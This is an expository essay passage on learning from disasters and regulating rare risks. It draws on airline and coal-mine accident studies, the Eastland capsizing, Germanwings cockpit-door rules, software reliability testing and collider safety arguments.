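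Wiener thinks experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public is often more worried about familiar, dramatic risks. He also argues that the best reason to act early is that we cannot learn from experience, rather than that we are uncertain. A government that is uncertain about an ordinary hazard can try a rule, watch what happens and correct it. Waiting is much less useful when there is no survivable precedent to learn from. Wiener does not recommend every possible precaution, however, because a measure against one catastrophe could make another more likely.

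His explanation draws on psychology and on reasoning about incentives, and some experimental results count against it. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, asked people what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, and described the cancer vividly. The amount did not change when the risk was ten times greater. In another experiment, people wanted about the same payment to accept a 1 percent chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as a certain shock.

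The two findings are compatible if attention depends on how easily people can picture a harm. A vivid description may then partly substitute for experience, so people could ignore an unfamiliar catastrophe for years and later demand action with little regard to its probability. To find out how common this neglect is, researchers would need a list of rare risks that deserved rules and a record of which ones received them. Experts would disagree about what belonged on the list because most of these risks have no accident rate to consult.

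## Do industries get safer after disasters?

A rule written after a disaster doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. American airlines and coal mines both became far less dangerous during the twentieth century. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) cites 24.8 accidents per million departures for American Airlines in 1957–60 and 3.8 in 1981–86. But engines, navigation and machinery also improved over those decades, so a falling accident rate isn't enough to show that anybody learned from the accidents.

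An accident could improve safety if the firm that had it changes how it works, other firms take it as a warning, or the government writes new rules or enforces the old ones. Researchers have tried to measure these effects, often with data on US airlines and coal mines, which have detailed public accident records.

### Why a better year usually follows a terrible one

Suppose that 100 airlines are equally safe and that each averages two incidents a year. By chance, about five of them will have five or more incidents in a given year, and those five will average about 5.4. The next year they will average about two, a drop of 63 percent, even if none of them has become safer.

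Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If a regulator had ordered the five unlucky airlines to retrain their pilots, the training would have appeared to work even if it had no effect. Real airlines are not equally safe, so one that has a terrible year is probably somewhat worse than average, and its accident rate will fall only part of the way back to the average.

The effect is even stronger for rare accidents. According to the management researcher Peter Madsen, a typical US coal mine has a fatal accident about once in 250 years. Of 250 such mines that had one this year, about 249 would have none next year, even without reforms. So researchers need to compare a mine's later record with the risk it would otherwise have faced, rather than with the year of the accident.

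### Does the firm that failed improve?

Haunschild and Sullivan studied 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Each additional event at an airline over three years was associated with about 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures the following year, compared with an average rate of about four. This small association was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for how varied the causes of an airline's accidents had been.

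Variety mattered more than the number of accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories and measured their variety with this formula:

D = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here *pᵢ* is the share of causes in category *i*. An airline whose accidents all had the same cause scores 0, and one with four equally common causes scores 1.39. After weighting recent years more heavily, they found that one standard deviation more variety, a typical difference between airlines, was associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, a difference equal to about 40 percent of the average rate.

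One airline executive said that his airline had two accidents within a year, one after a pilot took off without de-icing and the other after mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines. The accidents seemed unrelated, but the airline looked for a common cause and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had made both the pilot and the mechanics hurry. If only the de-icing accident had happened, the airline might simply have blamed the pilot.

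However, airlines whose accidents varied in cause had usually also had many recent accidents, and regression to the mean predicts that such airlines will improve anyway. The study controls for the number of accidents, but number and variety are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate.

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, found a much larger effect in a study of fatal accidents at US coal mines from 1983 to 2006. According to a news release from Brigham Young University, where he worked, a fatal accident reduced the chance of another at the same mine by about 85 percent over the next two years. A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by 7 percent for a year.

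The 85 percent figure may depend on very few events. The data include 938 fatal accidents. If the mines where they happened had each faced the average risk for the next two years, they would have had only seven or eight more fatal accidents in total, and an 85 percent reduction would leave about one. Mines that have fatal accidents are probably larger or riskier than average, so the expected number should be higher, but a few extra accidents could still change the estimate a lot.

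A later study, *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015, revised 2018), did not find the same effect. After a death at a mine, government inspections there rose by 31 percent in the first year, and less severe accidents fell by 14 percent in the second. Deaths and permanent disabilities did not change significantly. Deaths are so rare that the study could have missed a real reduction, but its results don't support a fall as large as the one Madsen found.

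### Finding lessons in random numbers

Rocket launches seem well suited to this kind of research because each one clearly succeeds or fails, and failures are hard to hide. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied launch organisations around the world and found that they learned more from failures than from successes. The more failures an organisation had experienced, the more likely its next launch was to succeed.

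*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* casts doubt on the usual way of testing whether failures make later attempts safer. That method uses the total numbers of past successes and failures to predict whether the next attempt will fail. The paper applies it to 1,000 simulated data sets in which every attempt has the same 1 percent chance of failure. In most of them, past failures still appeared to make later attempts safer, and the effect was statistically significant.

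Part of the problem is how the method groups attempts. All the attempts an organisation makes after its second failure, up to and including its third, have the same number of past failures. The only failure among them comes last, when the number of past successes is highest. The same happens between any two consecutive failures. The method therefore produces an estimate that past successes make failure more likely, balanced by an estimate that past failures make it less likely.

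The paper then uses data on more than 111,000 US liver transplants, counting a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day. On a subset of the real data, the usual method showed strong evidence of learning, but the effect was about twice as large when the researchers replaced the real deaths with random ones. They also used a simpler test of whether a death made the hospital's next transplant safer. The next patient's risk was about 0.7 percentage points higher, against an average risk of just over 1 percent.

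*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists both the launch study and Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study among studies that used similar models. It does not rerun either, and it says their other controls may reduce the problem. For now, though, both are weak evidence that organisations learn from their own failures.

### Do other firms learn, and do new rules help?

Looking at other firms largely avoids regression to the mean, because researchers don't select those firms for having had a bad year. Gowrisankaran and colleagues studied the five US coal mine disasters between 2000 and 2014 that killed at least five people. They left out the five mines involved and compared other mines in the same state with mines elsewhere, before and after each disaster. Google searches for "mining accident" rose most in the states where the disasters happened, so managers there probably felt more pressure.

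Their first version, *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Coal Mining*, covered all coal mines. The 2018 revision concentrates on underground mines and gives somewhat different results:

| Change at other mines in the state, about two years after a disaster | 2015 version | 2018 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Less severe accidents | −23% | −18% |
| Deaths | −68% | −80% |
| Coal mined per hour of work | −7% (weak evidence) | −11% |
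| Number of managers | +11% | More than +40% |

The reduction in less severe accidents is the most credible safety result. Deaths were also significantly lower in three of the eight quarters before a disaster, when the disaster could not yet have affected them, so Gowrisankaran and colleagues warn against taking the 80 percent figure at face value. The estimate for managers comes from only four disasters, though hiring more managers would be consistent with mines putting more effort into safety.

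Gowrisankaran and colleagues valued each life saved at $6.5 million and estimated that the lost output cost about 2.5 times as much as the added safety was worth. If deaths actually fell by less than 80 percent, the added safety was worth even less.

Madsen found a smaller effect nationwide. Each fatal accident reduced the chance of another at any US mine by about 2.5 to 3 percent. The data contain about 39 fatal accidents a year, so these small effects could add up.

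In the airline study, the airlines that improved after varied accidents of their own were mostly those that flew only one or a few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets showed no such effect, but their accident rates fell as the total distance flown by the whole industry grew. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that these airlines may have better access to information about other airlines' accidents. But technology and regulation also change as the total distance flown rises each year, so the study doesn't show which of these lowered their accident rates.

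The effect of new rules is even harder to measure. The mines near a disaster had no more inspections or penalties than before, so tougher enforcement doesn't explain why they became safer. Comparing states also can't show the effect of a national law, because it applies everywhere at once. Congress passed such a law in 2006, the year of two of the disasters, and Gowrisankaran and colleagues report no measurable change in severe accidents afterwards.

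Madsen's nationwide effect grew stronger three or four years after an accident, and BYU's release suggests tighter regulation was the likely reason. The timing fits, but the study did not test this explanation. There is better evidence that inspections in general reduce injuries. Gowrisankaran and colleagues cite research that found injuries fell at workplaces OSHA had randomly chosen to inspect, with no loss of sales or jobs. They also cite a study of mine enforcement that found very small effects.

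### How long do the lessons last?

The improvement that Madsen found at mines with a fatal accident began to fade after two years and was gone after about five. He suggested that staff turnover was partly responsible, because 37 percent of mine employees left each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, about a tenth of those employed at the time of the accident would remain after five years. Gowrisankaran and colleagues also found no lasting reduction in accidents at mines near a disaster, though output per hour may have stayed lower.

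Failures may still be easier to remember than successes. According to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), launch organisations lost what they had learned from successes faster than what they had learned from failures. The statistical problem with counting past failures also applies to this finding.

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) describes forgetting as part of a cycle in which serious errors play a dual role. A common example is NASA's space shuttle programme, which lost *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. Official reports blamed management failures for both losses. The *Columbia* investigators went through 30,000 documents and interviewed more than 200 people, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business.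 A thorough investigation can record what went wrong, but future managers still have to act on it.

A written standard can preserve a lesson after the people who learned it have left. Once the boiler code banned lap seams on large boilers, engineers could avoid them without remembering the Brockton explosion. Standards that depend on daily decisions are easier to forget. At the Texas City refinery, for example, managers skipped a required review.

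### Why a near miss can be reassuring

Near misses could remind industries of safety lessons without anyone getting hurt, and aviation has formal schemes for reporting them. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined whether US airlines learned from near misses. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but improved after near misses only when there were obvious signs of serious danger.

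The study could miss some of what airlines learned from subtle problems if airlines record those less consistently than obvious ones. Madsen also thought that airlines paid more attention to near misses than any other industry, so other industries may well learn less from theirs.

Georgetown University, where Dillon and Tinsley worked, points out that a near miss can end safely through luck. People can mistake that luck for a safe design. Suppose engineers find a fault and think it equally likely to cause a crash on one flight in 10 or on one in 1,000. If an aircraft then flies with the fault and lands safely, their estimate of the chance that the one-in-10 rate is correct should fall only from 50 percent to about 47 percent. A manager who takes the landing as proof that the aircraft can cope with the fault is therefore mistaken.

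Repeated near misses can make this worse, because each safe outcome makes the problem seem more normal. The many close encounters near Reagan National airport before the 2025 collision may be an example.

### When there are few accidents or none

Coal mines and airlines have had hundreds of accidents, but researchers still can't say with confidence how much safer a fatal accident makes the firm that had it. If a hazard has never caused an accident, firms can learn only from smaller failures and near misses, which seem to have prompted less improvement than fatal accidents did.

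It would also be hard to tell whether a rule for such a hazard was working. Suppose a country has 20 plants and each has a serious accident once every 250 years on average, like Madsen's typical mine. A rule that halved the risk would reduce the expected number of accidents over 25 years from two to one. A regulator could not tell that difference from luck.

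## Can a rule written after one disaster cause the next?

Regulators sometimes have only one major accident to learn from, and they may fit a rule too closely to it. Statisticians call a similar problem overfitting. An overfitted model follows the chance quirks of the data used to build it, so it describes those data very well but predicts new data badly.

Suppose a researcher takes ten noisy measurements of something that really follows a straight line. A straight line has two adjustable coefficients. A polynomial curve with more coefficients can bend closer to the points. If the noise has variance σ² and the curve has *k* coefficients fitted to *n* points, the expected squared errors are:

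- on the points used for fitting: σ²(1 − k/n)
- on new measurements at the same places: σ²(1 + k/n)

The straight line has an expected error of 0.8σ² on the old points and 1.2σ² on new ones. A curve with nine coefficients has expected errors of 0.1σ² and 1.9σ², so its error is one-eighth of the line's on the old points but almost 60 percent higher on new ones.

An accident also has both causes that will recur and details that won't. The *Titanic* sank slowly on a calm sea and stayed nearly level for most of the sinking, so the crew could launch most of the lifeboats. A rule that only requires more lifeboats works best if the next ship sinks the same way.

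An overfitted rule is shaped so closely by one accident that it neglects or worsens other hazards. This is different from getting the cause wrong, as the engineers who modified the Comet in early 1954 did. Unlike a statistical model fitted only to past cases, regulators can use knowledge from outside the accident. Physics explains why a top-heavy ship tips over, so they don't need many capsizings to learn it. A safety rule also changes the ship or aircraft, usually by adding something to it, whereas a bad statistical model only makes bad predictions.

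### From the *Titanic* to the *Eastland*

The British lifeboat rules in force in 1912 dated from 1894 and based the required number of boats on a ship's tonnage. The requirement stopped rising at 10,000 tons, so the *Titanic*, at more than 46,000 tons, needed only 16 boats. It carried 20, enough for about 38 percent of the people the ship could hold. After it sank in April 1912, killing about 1,500 people, governments and unions began to demand boats for far more of the people on board.

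The *Eastland* was a passenger steamer on the Great Lakes. The Jenks Shipbuilding Company of Port Huron, Michigan, completed it in 1903 and never built another passenger ship. *Remembering The Eastland* (Christensen, 2015) describes a narrow ship, 265 feet long and 38 feet wide, with a shallow draught for small harbours. The yard apparently shortened the design by 60 feet and added a deck after calculating its stability. Nobody tested the finished ship, and the rules did not require a test.

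The weight of the water in ten tanks at the bottom of the hull could steady the ship, but the crew had to empty the tanks to cross sandbars. The tanks had no gauges, so the engineers estimated the amount of water from how long the pumps had run.

In July 1904 the *Eastland* nearly capsized after leaving South Haven, Michigan. Smithsonian magazine's *The Eastland Disaster Killed More Passengers Than the Titanic and the Lusitania* gives the number of people on board as 3,000. In testimony published in the shipping journal Marine Review (1915), an inspector who was there put the number of passengers at 2,270, based on tickets. He said about 1,200 of them were on the roof, where orders allowed only 600, and that the ship leaned about 20 degrees and recovered when the crew let water into the tanks. Inspectors then ordered the company to keep water in the tanks at all times.

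In April 1912, after the *Titanic* sank, the head of the US Steamboat Inspection Service issued a circular that based lifeboat requirements on passenger numbers instead of tonnage. It also warned local inspectors that they would be personally responsible for accidents involving stability. The *Eastland* had too few lifeboats, so its passenger limit fell from 2,200 to 2,000 for the 1913 season.

Meanwhile, Congress was considering the Seamen's Act, which would require more boats and rafts. In December 1913 A. A. Schantz, an executive of another Great Lakes steamship company, told a Senate committee that the act would make ships top-heavy and would probably cause one on the lakes to capsize. President Wilson signed the act in March 1915, and it was due to take effect that November.

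The *Eastland*'s owners feared that the act would reduce how many passengers they could carry. In early July 1915 they added three lifeboats and six rafts to the top deck, and an inspector approved a new limit of 2,500 passengers and 70 crew. That spring the owners had also laid concrete over rotting wooden decks.

On 24 July, Western Electric employees and their families boarded the *Eastland* for a picnic, and by about 7:10 a.m. it was full. The ship leaned away from the wharf in the Chicago River, and twice the engineers brought it upright by adjusting the ballast. The third time, it kept tilting, and water poured in through open hatches and portholes. It rolled onto its side in 20 feet of water, still tied to the dock, and 844 people died. There was no time to launch the lifeboats. A dispatch in Marine Review reported that some lifeboats slid loose and swept people into the river.

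### What keeps a ship upright

A ship's weight acts downward through its centre of gravity. The water pushes upward through the centre of buoyancy, which is the centre of the underwater part of the hull. When the ship leans, more of the low side is under water, so the centre of buoyancy moves toward that side. A vertical line up from it crosses the ship's centreline at a point called the metacentre.

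The metacentric height is the distance from the centre of gravity up to the metacentre. The two forces turn a tilted ship back upright if the metacentre is higher, and further over if the centre of gravity is higher. Marine Review quoted a textbook minimum of about one foot for medium-sized steamers carrying cargo. The transport historian Hilton (1995) thought two to four feet was normal for a ship like the *Eastland*, with passengers moving about. According to Smithsonian magazine, changes to the *Eastland* had reduced its metacentric height to four inches.

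For small angles, a weight *w* moved a distance *d* across the deck tilts a ship by an angle θ:

tan θ = w × d / (displacement × metacentric height)

The ship's displacement, or total weight, was 2,600 tons by one estimate. If 133 people weighing 150 pounds each (10 tons in all) walk 20 feet across the deck, the ship tilts about 1.5 degrees with a metacentric height of three feet and about 13 degrees with one of four inches.

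### Did the lifeboats capsize the ship?

Adding weight above a ship's centre of gravity raises that centre by:

rise = added weight × height above the old centre / new displacement

This reduces the metacentric height by about the same amount. The estimates below use the 2,600-ton displacement. The heights are assumed because the ship's exact centre of gravity is uncertain.

| Added weight | Tons | Assumed height above the old centre | Rise |
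|---|---|---|---|
| Three lifeboats and six rafts | 10–14 | 20 feet | 0.9–1.3 inches |
| Concrete | 30–60 | 5 feet | 0.7–1.4 inches |
| 500 more passengers | 37.5 | 15 feet | 2.6 inches |

The concrete weighed several times as much as the boats but was lower down, so the effects were similar. If the concrete averaged 10 feet above the centre instead of five, its effect would double. The passenger row assumes that the old limit was still the 2,000 of 1913. If so, the new lifeboats had their biggest effect by allowing the owners to carry more people.

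According to Smithsonian magazine, Hilton concluded that the safety measures taken after the *Titanic* had made a poorly designed ship top-heavy. The estimates partly support this. If the ship had four inches of metacentric height left, the boats and rafts added in July had reduced it by about a fifth. The ship also recovered twice that morning, so a slightly larger margin might have saved it. An oiler testified that the crew emptied some of the ballast tanks every morning in Chicago. If so, empty tanks alone don't explain why the ship capsized on the first day it carried its new full load.

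There is also a good case against Hilton. Without the new boats, the concrete and the extra passengers, the metacentric height would still have been only eight or nine inches, less than the textbook minimum. The ship had nearly capsized eight years before the *Titanic* sank. Full ballast tanks would have helped much more than leaving off the new boats. For example, 100 tons of water 12 feet below the centre of gravity would have lowered that centre by more than five inches.

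In *The Eastland* (FitzHenry, 1935), a federal appeals court blamed only the ballast, upholding a finding that the engineer had mishandled the tanks and that the ship was otherwise seaworthy. But the court had to accept findings supported by substantial evidence, and it was deciding whether the owner could limit its liability. The engineer had died during the case and could no longer defend himself.

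Popular accounts often exaggerate the role of the Seamen's Act. The act was not yet in force when the Eastland's owners added lifeboats, and they could have kept a lower passenger limit instead. Lochbaum's *What is the “Eastland Phenomena”?* uses the ship's name for safety measures that unintentionally reduce safety. It says the owners added the boats to comply with new safety laws, and that the ship then had lifeboat space for everyone. Christensen, however, gives the boats and rafts a rated capacity of 776, about 30 percent of the people the ship could carry.

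Hilton's criticism applies better to the 1912 circular, which was in force. It let owners carry more passengers if they added lifeboats, but did not require anyone to check whether the ship could bear either. According to Marine Review, inspectors repeatedly testified that the law did not let them examine stability. The supervising inspector in Cleveland said his staff could not have calculated a metacentric height even if the government had ordered them to. So the lifeboat rules probably contributed to the disaster, but the lack of a stability rule was the more serious failure.

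### The stability rules that followed

The federal board of inquiry reported on 5 August 1915, less than two weeks after the disaster. It recommended that a board of naval architects approve the plans and stability of steam merchant ships above 100 gross tons, and any later alterations. It also wanted owners, until Congress acted, to run an inclining test whenever there was reason to doubt a ship's stability. In this test, engineers move a known weight across the deck, measure the tilt, and work out the metacentric height from the formula above.

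Chicago ordered stability tests for large passenger steamers without waiting for Congress. On the day of the board's report, a naval constructor tested the *Christopher Columbus* by moving 7,500 sandbags of 100 pounds each to one side of the ship. It tilted 12 degrees, and the experts on board called the test a success. Christensen, a retired Coast Guard captain, notes that the Coast Guard's simplified stability test now allows a tilt of up to 14 degrees.

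A law of February 1917 let supervising inspectors reduce passenger limits and required their approval for any increase. The board of naval architects took much longer, and the head of the inspection service kept asking for it in his annual reports. By 1922, local inspectors were using the construction rules of the American Bureau of Shipping, a private standards body. All the recommendations eventually became law or regulation.

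These stability rules also came from a single disaster, but they were not too specific to it, because an inclining test reveals a top-heavy ship whether the cause is lifeboats, concrete, an extra deck or bad design.

### Locked cockpit doors and Germanwings

On 11 September 2001, hijackers got into the cockpits of four American airliners, and nearly 3,000 people died. Congress called for stronger cockpit doors that November. The FAA gave airlines until April 2003 to fit doors that could resist forced entry and small-arms fire. An international standard extended a similar requirement to large airliners elsewhere.

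A pilot might collapse behind a locked cockpit door, so the cabin crew needed a way in. But a hijacker could force a flight attendant to reveal the entry code, so the pilots also needed a way to refuse. On the Airbus A320, an emergency code opens the door after a short delay unless someone in the cockpit moves a switch to "lock", which disables the keypad for several minutes. Whoever is in the cockpit therefore decides whether the door opens.

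On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the aircraft to descend. The captain tried to break down the door. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

Two earlier flights had exposed the danger. In November 2013 a Mozambican airliner crashed in Namibia, killing 33 people, and investigators concluded that the captain had locked out his co-pilot and crashed the plane deliberately. Three months later an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot locked out his captain and flew to Geneva to seek asylum, though nobody was hurt.

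An ordinary door might not have saved the Germanwings flight. In 1999 the captain of EgyptAir Flight 990 got back into the cockpit while the aircraft was diving, but it still crashed. American investigators attributed the crash to the relief co-pilot's actions, a finding Egypt disputes. But the Germanwings plane descended more slowly, and its captain would have had several minutes to intervene if he could have opened the door.

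Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines always keep two crew members in the cockpit, at least one of them a qualified pilot. American airlines already did this, usually by having a flight attendant step in when a pilot left. In 2016 the European agency relaxed its advice and let airlines decide after assessing the risks. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the practice in 2017.

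The two-person rule may also have been tailored too closely to one disaster. Swapping crew members can keep the cockpit door open longer, which gives a hijacker a better chance of getting in. The rule also lets more people into the cockpit, and a flight attendant may not be able to stop a determined pilot. The French investigators focused on pilots' mental health and medical confidentiality, and did not recommend redesigning the locks.

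### Telling an overfitted rule from a sound rule with a cost

Almost every safety rule has some drawback, and firms that dislike a rule will usually predict harm from it. Schantz was right about the Great Lakes, but his company would also have had to pay for more lifeboats. Congress needed a way to check his warning that didn't depend on his motives.

Regulators can check whether a proposed rule would create new dangers by testing it on accidents and near misses that did not inspire it, much as a statistician tests a model on data that wasn't used to fit it. The *Eastland*'s near capsizing in 1904 would have been a good test case for the lifeboat rules, because the weight of more boats would have made the ship lean further. Testing the cockpit door rules on EgyptAir 990 would have led regulators to ask what happens when the danger is already inside the cockpit. This method doesn't require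 a second accident of the same kind, so it could also help with AI rules written after the incidents of 2026.

They should also ask how the new equipment affects the rest of the system. For lifeboats, that meant calculating how much weight they added and how high it sat, or tilting the ship and measuring the result. The *Christopher Columbus* was tested within two weeks of the disaster, so cost and difficulty are poor reasons for not having tested the *Eastland*.

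The most useful way to judge whether a rule is overfitted is to ask whether a small change would remove the harm and keep the benefit. The lifeboat rules were overfitted by this measure, because regulators could easily have required a stability test before allowing an owner to add boats or passengers. Unstable ships would then have had to carry fewer people.

The cockpit door rule is harder to fix. Any override that lets a captain back in might also let in a hijacker who has threatened the crew. The rule therefore looks more like a sound one with a real drawback, although regulators could have focused more on pilots' mental health when they gave the person inside so much control.

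### When a narrow rule is still worth having

A narrow rule can save more lives than it takes, even if it causes an accident. The Mozambican and Germanwings crashes killed 183 people, about 6 percent of the number who died in the September 2001 attacks. If reinforced cockpit doors reduced the chance of another attack on that scale by more than about six percentage points over the same period, they saved more lives on average than the crashes took. It's difficult to know whether they did, because airports also improved screening and passengers became more willing to fight hijackers.

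Narrow rules are also quick to write and, like the old rule on fusible plugs in boilers, easy to check. The proposed board of naval architects, by contrast, still had not been approved years after the *Eastland* capsized. Some narrow rules, such as the boiler code's ban on lap seams, create no obvious new hazard.

Lifeboat rules may also have saved more than 844 people in later sinkings around the world. But that would only show they were better than no new rules. Adding a stability test would have kept the extra lifeboats on ships that could safely carry them and would probably have stopped the *Eastland* from taking on 2,500 passengers.

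## How much can be proved about an accident that has never happened?

Regulators with no accident to study can still count how many times a system has run without failing. By the rule of three, after *n* such runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives:

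(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures over that many trials would be less than 5 percent. After 100 safe flights of a new aircraft, for example, the true crash rate could still be about 3 in 100.

Under American guidance for airliners, a critical system should fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. To prove this by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure.

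| Failure rate to prove | Failure-free hours needed | Testing one unit | Testing 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

These figures depend on the failure rate staying constant and the test matching real use. De Havilland's test of the Comet cabin did not match real use.

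A short record proves very little about yearly risks. Ten years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly chances above about 26 percent.

### Why software is so hard to test

Software fails because of design faults, not wear. These faults are there from the start but cause a failure only when a particular input occurs. An engineer can make a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but a programmer can't add a similar margin against an input that nobody thought of.

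In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement can still take too long to show that a program meets the target. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

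Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also found diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose only 3.7-fold. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

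Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it a 50% chance of failing within the next 1,000 hours. Someone who concludes from the same test that the program will probably run for a million hours must have more or less believed that already.

A good record with other products helps only a little. If a company's last ten projects all met their targets, and we know nothing else about its methods, the same kind of calculation gives the next project an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers had achieved ultra-high reliability in complex software, they could not confirm it until the software had been used a great deal.

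In their follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say this is still true, although faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. Such tests leave doubt about whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the common belief that they had set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, since a nuclear protection system may need only a few lines of code, and engineers can know much more about it than about an air traffic control network.

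### Working out a failure rate from the parts

Engineers who cannot test a whole system for long enough often calculate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If several failures must happen together, engineers multiply their probabilities, provided the failures are independent. If any one failure would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when these are small.

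Butler and Finelli give an example that works as a small fault tree. Separate teams write three programs for the same flight computer. The programs make the same calculation once a second and vote on the answer, so the computer fails if at least two are wrong at once. Each program is wrong once in a million calculations:

- Two particular programs are wrong together: 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹²
- Any of the three possible pairs is wrong: 3 × 10⁻¹²
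- The computer fails during an hour: 3,600 × 3 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

A single program would give a wrong answer about once in 280 hours, while the voting computer would fail about once in 93 million hours. The improvement depends almost entirely on the assumption that the programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. They found that more than one version failed on the same input far more often than would be expected if the failures were independent. One likely reason is that some inputs are difficult for every programmer.

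Even if only one error in a thousand came from a misunderstanding that affected all three programs, the computer would fail about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, more than 300 times the first estimate. Engineers can't easily rule out shared errors this rare, because finding them takes as long as finding failures of the whole system.

A fault tree also leaves out any cause its analysts did not think of. The committee that studied the first Comet crash near Elba would have left out cabin fatigue. Fault trees are still useful for comparing designs and finding weak points, and the US reactor risk study of 1975 used them on a large scale. They work best on simple systems. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that designers should keep the number of interacting components low enough for this kind of analysis.

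### Precursors and expert judgement

In precursor analysis, engineers count precursors and estimate the chance that each could have become a full accident:

accident rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor becomes an accident

Aircraft near Reagan National airport, for example, had 85 close encounters before the 2025 collision. If analysts had given each one even a 1 in 100 chance of ending in a collision, they would have expected 0.85 collisions. Unlike the count of encounters, the 1 in 100 is a guess, but analysts can improve such guesses by studying how far apart the aircraft were and what kept them apart.

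When an accident has never happened, analysts have to use a model or expert judgment to estimate the chance that a small failure will escalate into it. They also have to recognise which small failures could do so. A long record with no precursors is reassuring only if somebody was looking for the right ones.

In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) think expert judgement will remain important because much of the uncertainty about safety comes from limited knowledge. Experts should therefore say how confident they are as well as how low they think the risk is. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a shutdown system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the overall chance of failure could be as high as about 1 percent,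 which is 1,000 times the limit the expert gave.

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg apply the same reasoning to arguments that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), they write the probability of a catastrophe X as:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here A means that the safety argument is sound. The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, and the second is the risk if it contains a serious error. A published risk estimate usually covers only P(X | A), the risk given that the argument is sound.

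The main example is the safety of particle colliders. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) describes three disasters that physicists have considered. A collision might cause vacuum decay, in which empty space tips into a new state that spreads and destroys everything in its path. It might create a strange form of matter that converts the Earth into more of itself. Or it might make a tiny black hole that sinks to the Earth's centre and consumes the planet.

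In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders could not plausibly trigger vacuum decay. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, sometimes with far more energy than any collider can produce. The 2008 safety review of the Large Hadron Collider also cited the long survival of the solar system.

Suppose such an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that one argument of this quality in 1,000 contains a serious error, and that the chance of disaster would then be 1 in 10,000. The formula gives:

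0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

The total risk is about a hundred times the published estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the formula doesn't provide a way to estimate the real ones. The hardest value to estimate is the risk if the argument is wrong. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and most physics experiments would be harmless even if nobody had written a safety review. If the collider would be just as safe were the argument wrong, the possibility of error doesn't increase the total risk.

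Reviewers can reduce the problem by finding a separate argument for the same conclusion. For example, physicists also expected any tiny black hole to evaporate almost immediately, and that argument does not depend on the cosmic-ray record. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious error, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. As with the three computer programs, this holds only if the arguments do not share a mistake.

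### Does our own survival mislead us?

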